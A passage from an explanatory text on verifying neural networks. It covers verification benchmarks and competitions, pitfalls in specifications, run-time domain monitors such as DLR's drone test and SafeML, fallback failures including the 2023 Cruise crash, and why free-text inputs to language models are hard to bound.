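That number can still be enormous, up to 2ⁿ cases if n neurons could be either on or off in the region. A narrower region helps because it fixes some neurons as on or off. For example, in the quarter where x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0.5, b is always zero and the verifier has nothing to split. For a network with 300 neurons, all undecided, the limit is about 10⁹⁰ cases, but a narrow region that leaves only 20 undecided reduces it to about a million.

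### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Cordeiro and colleagues call ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark for neural network verification. It comes from the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft and consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers about an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. Engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software helped write the properties. Property 3, for example, requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

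Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2017 together with Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks. An SMT solver decides whether any values can satisfy a list of constraints. To prove Property 3, the user lists the limits on the inputs, the network's arithmetic and the opposite of the desired output, namely that the network advises "clear of conflict". If no values satisfy all the constraints, no counterexample exists.

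The benchmark now has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

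Verifiers have become faster, but nobody knows how to build a complete verifier that is quick on every network. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns each of a set of logic puzzles into a small network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A complete verifier that was quick on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which no known method can do.

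### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between neural network verifiers. Each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run through the network. The best verifier on each benchmark receives 100 points, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with a thousand. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost.

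Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It solved all 1,080 instances from safeNLP, a text benchmark, and 91% of the rest. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

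The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Proven | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| cGAN (generated road images) | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
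| ViT (small photographs) | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16 (large photographs) | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

An instance counts as solved if the verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample, so a claim that a verifier "solves 80% of instances" does not show how many properties it proved. More than a third of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples, and no verifier proved any traffic-sign property.

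### What makes a query hard

The difficulty of proving a property depends less on how many inputs a network has than on how many of them can vary, and by how much. VGG16 has 30,000 times as many inputs as ACAS Xu and 10,000 times as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties. One likely reason is that some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, although others allow all 150,528 numbers in the image to change slightly.

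The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a drone stable throughout a region of possible states, not just close to one example. It has only six inputs and 275 parameters, but NNV, which placed fifth overall, solved just 9 of its 80 instances, and PyRAT, which placed third, solved 8. Both tools solved these instances only by finding counterexamples.

The type of calculation also matters. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances but only 62% of the ViT instances, even though the ViT networks have the same number of inputs and far fewer parameters. The ViT networks are small vision transformers, whose *attention* layers are harder to bound than ReLU because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks' proposers removed instances that were too easy. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances,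 but this result needs checking because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and the ViT benchmark contains few false properties that would expose a wrong proof.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are undecided, without changing any output. Unfinished proofs then have more cases left to check. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances of the resulting benchmark, but SuperSimple, a basic verifier that calculates bounds without splitting, solved 43%.

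For a fixed network, a property proven over one region also holds over any smaller region inside it. If the factory proves something about its sorter for lamp brightness within 10% of the target, it needs no new proof after tightening the limit to 5%. A proof over a small region doesn't cover a larger one, though, and many proven regions are very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, an indoor camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Vibration could easily move a bolted camera further than that.

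Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Kaulen tested six image classifiers that he had trained for this purpose on 10,000 properties each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Two had been trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness levels (out of 255) in every pixel of small photographs, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 7% and 14% of their properties. For two trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels, it ran out of time on only about 1%, even though the regions were wider. But these two classified only 57% and 58% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 84% and 85% for the first two. If the factory can hold its lighting steady, it can use the more accurate kind of network.

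### Replacing pixels with a generator

A region defined by pixel limits often poorly matches the images a camera might capture. If the sorter's region lets each pixel vary by 5%, it includes millions of speckled images that no change in lighting could produce, but it excludes a photograph of the same screw turned by ten degrees.

A *generator* can describe the variation in fewer numbers. It is a network trained to turn a few inputs into a realistic image, and the developer joins it to the network under test:

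few variables → generator → image → network under test → output

The verifier treats the whole chain as one network, so it searches only the few variables. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, the network under test steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator has four inputs. Two are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the other two, which range from −0.8 to 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. Each property requires the steering command to stay close to a simple formula. Nine verifiers solved all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

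The chain of generator and network under test has more parameters than the network alone, so it can still be hard to verify. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator with five inputs produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances, while the basic verifier n2v solved only 6.

Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training data included no photographs taken through dusty lenses, the proof probably doesn't cover them, however widely the four or five variables range. The generator may also produce images that no real camera would take, and a counterexample among those may not matter in practice. To check for missing images, the factory could take new photographs and search for the generator inputs that reproduce each one most closely. The proof does not cover photographs that differ greatly from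 their closest reproductions.

In the cGAN benchmark, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the two distances to match. A proof shows that the networks agree, but both could have learned the wrong apparent size for a vehicle at 20 metres.

### Systems that influence their own inputs

All these queries concern a single calculation, but a controller's output affects its next input. Suppose a cart starts within 1 metre of a target, and a faulty controller increases that distance by 10% at each step. After ten steps the cart can be 2.6 metres away, so the limit on its starting position no longer bounds the controller's input.

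*Reachability analysis* follows the whole set of possible states forward in time:

1. Start with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Calculate bounds on the controller's output over that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a new set that contains every state the system could reach before the controller acts again.
4. Check the new set against the safety requirement, then repeat from step 2 until the end of the chosen period.

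Each set must contain every reachable state, but it may also contain states that the system can never reach, and this excess can grow quickly. Suppose a better controller moves the cart halfway to the target at each step. If the cart starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.5 of the target after one step and within 0.001 after ten. A verifier that uses plain intervals bounds the position between −1 and 1 and the movement between −0.5 and 0.5, but doesn't track how the movement depends on the position. It adds the two intervals and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about −58 to 58. Practical tools avoid much of this excess by keeping formulas that link the movement to the position.

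*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control problems. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than many of those in VNN-COMP. In one problem, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the car behind must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

Harder problems needed a narrower set of starting states. The table lists three cases where a tool could not prove the property for the full set.

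| Problem | Tool | Full starting set | Set for which the proof worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone reaching a set height | JuliaReach | Six quantities within 0.4 of zero | Within 0.004 of zero |
| Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach | Two velocities within 0.28 of zero | Within 0.14 of zero |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | CORA | Four quantities, each with its own range | 40% of each range |

For the drone, the smaller set has a trillionth of the original volume, so the proof covers almost none of the intended conditions. This limitation is partly due to the tool, since CORA proved the property for the full set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes after dividing the set into 1,024 pieces. No tool proved the docking property for the full set. CORA's simulations of the spacecraft looked stable, but its calculated set of reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues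 attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety rule, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft.

Training a controller on whole sets of states can also make it easier to verify. In one problem, where the controller steers a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify one trained in the usual way. JuliaReach could verify only the one trained on sets.

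The result also depends on what we assume the rest of the system does. One version of VerticalCAS, the system from DLR's coverage study, must keep two aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA proved that it keeps them that far apart for two of the four starting rates of descent when the pilot always responds with a medium acceleration. When the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration that the advice permits, it does so for only one.

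These proofs cover a limited period. To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system cannot leave in one step. If the cart with the better controller starts between −1 and 1, its next position is between −0.5 and 0.5. That is inside the original range, so every later position will be too. A proof about one step therefore bounds all future inputs. VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark tests this kind of property on control systems with two to six state variables. Three verifiers solved all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. Such a proof still assumes that the equations of motion are right and that nothing outside the model, such as a gust of wind, pushes the system out of the set.

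### Proving the wrong thing

A verifier checks the property as written, which may not be what the engineer meant. For example, if an engineer swaps the limits of a permitted temperature range, the temperature must be above 25 and below 15 degrees. No input satisfies this, so no counterexample exists and any property is trivially true. To catch such mistakes, the engineer can check that the specification accepts a few inputs known to be valid. The engineer can also run the verifier on a property that should be false and check that it finds a counterexample.

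Units are another source of error. Sasaki and colleagues describe VerticalCAS as advising climbs at 1,500 feet per second, which is about 1,000 miles per hour. They almost certainly mean feet per minute, and the mistake may be only in the text. But a verifier would accept either unit, and a proof that used the wrong one would not apply to the real system.

Long specifications make mistakes harder to spot. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a rule that small changes to an image should not change its label. The rule takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, because the user has to write limits for each pixel separately. The user also has to state the opposite of the desired property, as with Reluplex. A new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, adds a formal grammar and stricter checks, and every benchmark in the main part of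 the 2026 competition was available in it. The new version can catch invalid specifications, but it can't tell whether a valid one describes the property the user intended.

For images, the region is usually the hardest part to define, because nobody can specify exactly which images a network will meet in use. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, engineers commonly draw a small region around each training image instead. If the factory proves that its sorter labels 10,000 photographs of brass screws correctly under small changes in every pixel, the proof doesn't cover a brass screw whose photograph falls outside all 10,000 regions.

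A tool can check the right property against the wrong model of the system. In one of the ARCH-COMP problems, a controller must swing a pendulum into a target range within half a second and keep it there. Three tools proved that it does, but the fourth, immrax, found that it doesn't, because it modelled the controller as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Both answers may be correct for the system each tool analysed, so the engineer has to know which model matches the real equipment.

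### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers store them with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Different hardware may add the terms of a network's sums in a different order, so two computers can produce slightly different outputs from the same network and input.

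Rounding matters when an output is very close to the limit. If a verifier proves that the score for "brass" is always higher than the score for "steel", but the smallest difference is 0.0000001, rounding could reverse the order in the real sorter. An engineer can guard against this by proving a larger margin, such as 0.01, and checking that rounding errors are smaller than that margin. Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say it does so when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't make the same claim for graphics processors.

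To allow for rounding, VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the specified limits. One verifier could therefore correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside those limits. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the limits. If the output violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample still receives its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a verifier that reported a proof.

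Verifiers can have bugs even when their methods are sound. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, an unfinished verifier, had 955, which its developer blames partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Two benchmarks are designed to expose such faults. SAT ReLU contains puzzles with known answers, and SuperSimple got 14 of its 100 instances wrong. SoundnessBench contains false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find by ordinary search.

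A user can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a claim of "proven" is harder to check. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, users can run a second verifier that uses a different method, although this will not reveal an error in the specification if both verifiers use it.

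## Keeping a running system within its specified inputs

Tests and proofs about a restricted domain apply only while the inputs stay in that domain. Developers can't avoid this limit by proving a property for every input that might ever arrive. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) points out that those inputs may cover almost the whole input space, which is too large to verify.

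Builders can keep out-of-domain inputs away from the system or add a *monitor*, a component that checks at run time whether each input is in-domain. When the monitor rejects an input, the system takes a safe action called a *fallback*. The sorter, for example, might stop the belt and call a worker.

### Calculating the failure probability

If the fallback is always safe, a monitored system can still fail in two ways. It can get an in-domain input wrong, or it can get an out-of-domain input wrong after the monitor has missed it. Let q be the share of inputs that are out-of-domain, m the share of those that the monitor misses, and p_in and p_out the failure rates inside and outside the domain. Then

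P(failure) ≈ (1 − q) × p_in + q × m × p_out

Suppose 1% of inputs are out-of-domain, the system fails on one in a million inputs inside the domain and 10% outside it, and the monitor catches 95% of exits. The total is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 51 failures per million inputs, and missed exits cause 50 of them. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

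| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 1,001 |
| Monitor catches 95% of exits | 51 |
| Same monitor, and no failures at all inside the domain | 50 |
| Monitor catches 99% of exits | 11 |
| Monitor catches 95%, but only 0.1% of inputs are out-of-domain | 6 |

Once in-domain failures are this rare, more testing or proof inside the domain achieves almost nothing. Judging a claim of "one failure in a million" therefore requires knowing how often inputs leave the domain and how many of those exits the monitor misses.

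Monitors also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly rejects 5% of in-domain inputs, a million inputs produce 9,500 real alarms and 49,500 false ones, so only about 16% of alarms are real. Workers may stop taking alarms seriously when most are false. Reducing the share of inputs that leave the domain to 0.1% makes the system safer, but under 2% of alarms would then be real.

The figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get because q and p_out describe inputs the builders may never have seen. The formula also needs the failure rate for the exits the monitor misses, which may differ from the rate for all exits. If the monitor mostly misses inputs just outside the domain, the system may still handle them correctly. If the monitor tends to miss the same inputs that the system gets wrong, the failure rate may be much higher. If that rate were 50% instead of 10%, the total would be about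 251 failures per million.

### Excluding inputs physically or by procedure

Physical exclusion is the strongest measure because it doesn't have to detect anything, like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's comparison. The sorter's hood blocks even lights that nobody listed, unless someone leaves it open. A switch that stops the belt whenever the hood opens would keep the sorter from running uncovered.

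Procedures are weaker because people forget them or work around them. For example, a rule that staff must wash oily screws fails whenever someone skips the washing.

Vehicles are usually restricted in where and when they can operate. *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, suggests confining a slow automated taxi to a thoroughly tested area, with fixed routes and times of day. Engineers can then allow more conditions as tests show them to be safe. A *geofence*, a boundary that exists only in software, can keep the vehicle inside the area, but only if the vehicle knows its position.

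### Range and format checks

A range check compares a measurement with its limits, and a format check compares a message with its grammar. Both are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove correct. They are weaker than physical exclusion because they depend on accurate measurements and cover only the parameters someone listed.

To check a drone's height above the ground against a limit, a monitor needs a terrain map as well as satellite positioning. Satellite positioning gives the drone's height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor has to subtract the terrain's elevation. If the map is off by 10 metres, even a correctly programmed check will accept the wrong heights.

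The monitor also has to keep working when the rest of the system fails. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, a 2018 paper on unmanned aircraft, describes monitors that can enforce limits on altitude, speed and location and start emergency procedures. But the monitor ran on the same hardware as the flight controls, so a single hardware fault might disable both.

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a later project at DLR with Volocopter, a maker of electric aircraft. Engineers wrote the monitoring rules in a specification language called RTLola and generated the monitor from them. They could use the same core monitor on recorded flights, in simulations and in test flights, adding a separate layer to adapt it to each. This reduces the risk that the rules used in flight differ from the ones that were tested.

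### A flight test of domain monitoring

In its concept paper, EASA asks designers to build systems that can check that their inputs stay within the specified ranges and distribution. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such a check at DLR with a six-rotor drone standing in for an air taxi. A neural network searched images from the drone's downward-facing camera for people on the landing site.

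The researchers chose the network's ODD from the available training data and their own judgement. They then flew some flights outside it on purpose.

| Parameter | Permitted range | Values flown outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | 45° forwards and 45° backwards |

A geofence also kept the drone over the airfield, where the background was plain, and away from the trees, streets and cars beyond it. One monitor checked height, speed, camera angle and position. Another checked four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. A *safety switch* treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the input.

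In October 2022, the team made 12 flights, all but the first over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. Six flights broke at least one limit. The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand and compared the network's performance on all 587 with that on the images inside the ODD.

| | All images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins that the network found (recall) | 51% | 87% |
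| Share of its detections that were correct (precision) | 74% | 96% |

The limits clearly separate conditions where the network works fairly well from those where it doesn't. Even within them, it missed 13% of the mannequins, and a domain monitor can't help with those misses. The network can process up to 15 images a second, so a hovering aircraft would get many chances to spot a person, but this helps less if the person is hard to see in every image.

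For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same as in the clear images, so they would not have revealed the blur. But the edge measure never exceeded 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in the clear ones, so any threshold between those values would have separated them. Milder blur might be harder to separate from clear images.

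The test didn't include a working fallback, because the monitors were not connected to the autopilot. An operator on the ground saw the warnings on a video feed. Torens and colleagues don't report how often the monitors missed exits or raised false alarms, so their results don't give a value for m in the failure formula.

### Statistical distance from the training data

Inputs can shift while every measurement stays within its range. If the sorter's lamp dims by 4%, each photograph passes a 5% limit, but the photographs as a group are darker than the training data. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes detecting such shifts by comparing groups of inputs.

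For each feature of the input, such as brightness, SafeML draws one curve for the training data and one for recent inputs, then measures how far apart they are. Each curve, called an *empirical cumulative distribution function*, shows what share of the examples have a given value or less. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between the curves. If 50% of the training photographs have a brightness of 120 or less, compared with 90% of recent ones, and the gap is no wider anywhere else, the distance is 0.4. The *Wasserstein distance* is the area between the curves, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

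SafeML works as follows.

1. During training, store the curves for each feature and each class, such as "brass" and "steel".
2. In operation, collect recent inputs in a buffer and sort them by the class that the network gives them.
3. Calculate the distance between the new curves and the stored ones.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, trust the network. If it is slightly above, collect more inputs. If it is far above, hand over to a person or another system.

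The method relies on a link between a model's accuracy and how far its inputs are from the training data, so it works without the correct answers, which are rarely available for new inputs in operation. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) tested this link in *Keep your Distance*, using classifiers trained on simulated driving. For one classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.083 for the examples it got wrong and 0.019 for those it got right.

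But distance is only a rough guide to accuracy. Aslansefat and colleagues tried SafeML on an artificial dataset called XOR, in which the class depends on a combination of two features. In its worst test, a linear classifier was right 51% of the time, but SafeML estimated its accuracy at 76% to 99%, depending on the distance measure. SafeML can also underestimate accuracy, since a network may perform well despite a shift that SafeML rates as serious.

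SafeML also evaluates inputs in batches rather than one at a time. Farhad and colleagues calculated that their driving example needed 91 samples, and they used 120, which took four seconds to collect. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time. One strange image in a batch of 120 changes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by less than 0.01, so SafeML is better suited to detecting a gradual change, such as a dimming lamp, than a single unfamiliar object.

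Choosing the threshold is difficult too. Farhad and colleagues based theirs on the distances of misclassified examples, but the balance between real and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving. Their later paper, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), tested SafeML on traffic signs with artificial fog and frost. With thresholds from the earlier work, one distance measure rejected no batches and missed 104 bad ones. The Wasserstein distance missed no bad batches but rejected 517 batches, 353 of them wrongly.

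They proposed replacing the distance threshold with a continuous uncertainty score calibrated on corrupted images. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, this score led to 139 rejections, 16 of them wrong, and missed 15 bad batches. The number of bad batches implied by these results varies between measures, so the counts are only a rough guide. The score was less reliable for unfamiliar corruptions. At a more lenient setting, none of the 11 rejections for fog and frost was wrong, but 5 of the 13 were wrong for two kinds of blur absent from the calibration data. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning cites SafeML, but still lists setting the threshold as a challenge.

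Finally, SafeML measures each feature separately and averages the results, so it can miss a change in how features are combined. Suppose half the training screws were long and brass, and half were short and steel. A batch split equally between short brass screws and long steel ones would have the same distributions of length and colour, so the overall comparison would show no shift. Comparing each class separately might reveal the change, but only if the network still labelled the screws correctly. DLR's image monitor avoids this weakness by using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how features vary together.

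### Learned novelty detectors

Some domain limits are not simple to measure. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can locate the car, but detecting fog may require computer vision. If the vision system uses machine learning, it will make mistakes, and so will the domain detector that depends on it.

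To train a domain detector, engineers need examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain. They then choose a threshold that catches essentially all exits without too many false alarms. A *novelty detector* has the related but harder task of recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The National Academies conclude that novelty detection is never perfect, because a network learns only the features its training requires. If the sorter has learned to distinguish screws by colour and length, and every training screw had a right-handed thread, it may not have learned to represent thread direction. In that case, its internal features will be the same for a left-handed screw as for an ordinary one, and a novelty detector that uses those features will miss it. More varied training data help, but nobody can guarantee that they include every kind of variation that matters.

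Measuring how often a novelty detector fails is also difficult. Engineers can hold back some unusual inputs and count how many the detector catches, but the result is valid only if future novelties resemble those inputs, which they cannot check before deployment. The report gives no error rates for such detectors, so it supports the claim that they make mistakes but not any particular value of m.

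In an *open world*, new things also appear inside the stated domain. A new type of vehicle can turn up on a dry motorway in daylight, and no check on road type, light or weather will reject it. The National Academies therefore recommend that engineers continually collect data on each novelty, retrain the system and adjust its behaviour. Retraining changes the network, so earlier tests and proofs may no longer apply. The screw factory has less of this problem because it chooses its screws.

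Wei and Liu propose running the verifier during operation instead. Before the system uses an output, the verifier checks a small region around the current input, and the system stops if the check fails. Successive video frames are similar, so the verifier can reuse much of its earlier work, which made it up to 100 times faster in their experiments. But proving that small changes to an image would not alter its label doesn't show that the label is right.

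### When the fallback is unsafe

A monitor's usefulness depends on the action that follows its alarm. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a Level 3 automated driving system can hand control to a driver, but a Level 4 system cannot rely on one, so it has to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself, usually by slowing down and parking somewhere safe.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how parking can do harm. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and steered right but still hit her. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the taxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was critically injured but survived.

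According to Fox Business, the engineering consultancy Exponent later identified three errors. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position. Limits on location, weather or time of day would not have prevented this, because the trouble began with a sudden event on an ordinary street. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in traffic, but the taxi's decision to do so relied on the same faulty perception of the crash.

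Cruise paused its driverless operations on 26 October and recalled its cars to update the software. The company estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). Under the 3/p rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. Engineers are therefore more likely to find this kind of fault by simulating collisions than through ordinary driving.

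Less dramatic fallback failures can also add up. In the earlier calculation, the system used its fallback on 59,000 of every million inputs. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses, it adds 59 failures per million inputs, which is more than the 51 from all other causes. False alarms account for about 50 of the 59 fallback failures.

A more sensitive monitor can then make the system less safe. Suppose engineers lower its threshold so that it catches 99% of exits but wrongly rejects 20% of in-domain inputs. Failures from missed exits fall from 50 to 10 per million inputs, but the fallback now handles about 208,000 of those inputs and fails on 208 of them. Total failures double from about 110 to 219. The best threshold therefore depends on how safe the fallback is, and engineers have to test the fallback under the conditions that trigger it.

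Handing over to a person takes time, so the warning has to come before the system reaches its limit. If a drone with an altitude limit of 50 metres is climbing at 2 metres per second and its pilot needs five seconds to react, the warning must come by 40 metres. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes training monitors to predict from a series of observations when a system is about to leave its domain. Such a prediction could give the pilot more time, but it can also be wrong.

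An aircraft cannot pull over and stop as a car can. If DLR's detector wrongly reports a person on the landing site, the air taxi can hover and repeat the check, go to another site or request help from a pilot. Torens and colleagues warn that if false detections occur at several sites at once, perhaps because of an attack, a taxi with little battery charge may have nowhere left to land.

The National Academies suggest gradual responses to uncertainty, so a system may not always need to abandon its task. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and approach until its cameras have a better view. At night, it can also turn up its headlights.

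Engineers must also decide when the system may resume normal operation. If a drone's height varies between 49 and 51 metres, a single limit at 50 will switch the network off and on repeatedly. Requiring the drone to descend to 45 metres before the network resumes would prevent this, but the fallback would have to run for longer.

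## Why free text is hard to bound

A chatbot that takes orders for screws has to handle whatever customers type. Their messages are *free text*, meaning natural language with no enforced format or vocabulary. No gauge can measure free text, and nobody can set upper and lower limits for it as DLR did for the drone's height and speed.

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list and the maximum message length are both finite, so the input domain is finite too. But it is very large, and its size is only one of several problems that make free text hard to bound.

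### The number of possible messages

Suppose the list has 50,000 tokens. A message of 20 tokens, or roughly 15 English words, can then be any of

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

strings. At a million tests per second, trying every two-token message would take about 42 minutes, and trying every three-token message would take about four years. For 20 tokens, it would take about 3 × 10⁸⁰ years. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, about 10³⁴ would remain. The chatbot also has to cope with the gibberish, because an attacker attempting *prompt injection*, which slips instructions into a model's input, doesn't have to write sensible sentences.

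A *black-box* verifier can send inputs to a model and read the outputs, but it cannot look inside. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, state that a sound verifier of this kind needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of permitted strings. They give no proof, but a short argument leads to the same conclusion:

1. Suppose a verifier declares a property proven after trying every string except one.
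2. Imagine a second model that gives the same answers to all the strings tried, but an unacceptable answer to the remaining one.
3. The verifier receives the same answers from both models, so it also declares the property proven for the second model, where it is false. The verifier is therefore not sound.

Random sampling with the 3/p rule avoids this limit because it makes only a statistical claim.

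The argument doesn't show that verifying language models is impossible either, because a verifier that can read a model's weights may be able to rule out many strings at once. In an extreme case, if the weights show that a model ignores everything after the first token, 50,000 tests cover every message.

Restricting inputs to a grammar can also help. If the chatbot accepts only a date between 2000 and 2099, it has 36,525 valid inputs, and at one query per second a tester can try them all in about ten hours. But if it accepts two such dates, there are 1.3 billion valid inputs, which would take 42 years to test. For a grammar that large, the verifier also needs a compact description of the system, like the internal states of the two date parsers compared earlier.

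Agarwal and colleagues try to produce such a description for language models. They convert a simple model into a *weighted automaton*, which has a limited number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. Their method needs the model's output for every pairing of a beginning with an ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ outputs. The method applies to models with a single layer, and the researchers have not yet tried it on real models.

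Free text is hard to bound mainly because it has no way to group inputs that is as natural as a box of pixel values. Such a box contains infinitely many points, but bounds can cover all of them at once because a network's calculations vary continuously with pixel values. The number of possible texts is therefore not the decisive obstacle.

### Distance and meaning

Changing a photograph's pixels slightly almost never changes what it shows, so a verifier can check that a model gives the same label to every image within a small distance of the original. To do the same for sentences, the verifier would need a distance that is small when two sentences mean the same thing and large when they don't.

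Free text is hard to bound because the number of changed words or characters doesn't reliably measure the change in meaning. "Send the brass screws" and "Do not send the brass screws" differ by only two words but require opposite actions. "Cancel my order" and "I no longer want those screws" require the same action but have no words in common. Adding a single character changes "10 boxes" to "100 boxes".

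Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give an example where the variety of possible phrasings could have legal consequences. Proposed laws would require a chatbot to admit that it isn't human when a user asks. Users can ask in almost endless ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", and the chatbot must recognise all of them to comply every time.

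The Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output changes per unit of change in the input, is also less useful for free text. A small L is usually desirable for an image classifier, but forcing L to be small could make a chatbot worse, because it should respond very differently when a customer adds "not" to a message.

Agarwal and colleagues make a related objection. A Lipschitz limit on a language model uses distances between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text in the model, rather than between the texts themselves. The calculated limit also gets looser with every layer. Enforcing a tight limit would weaken the model's attention mechanism, which sometimes has to focus sharply on a single important token. They cite experiments in which training to enforce such a limit reduced accuracy and produced guarantees that covered only tiny changes.

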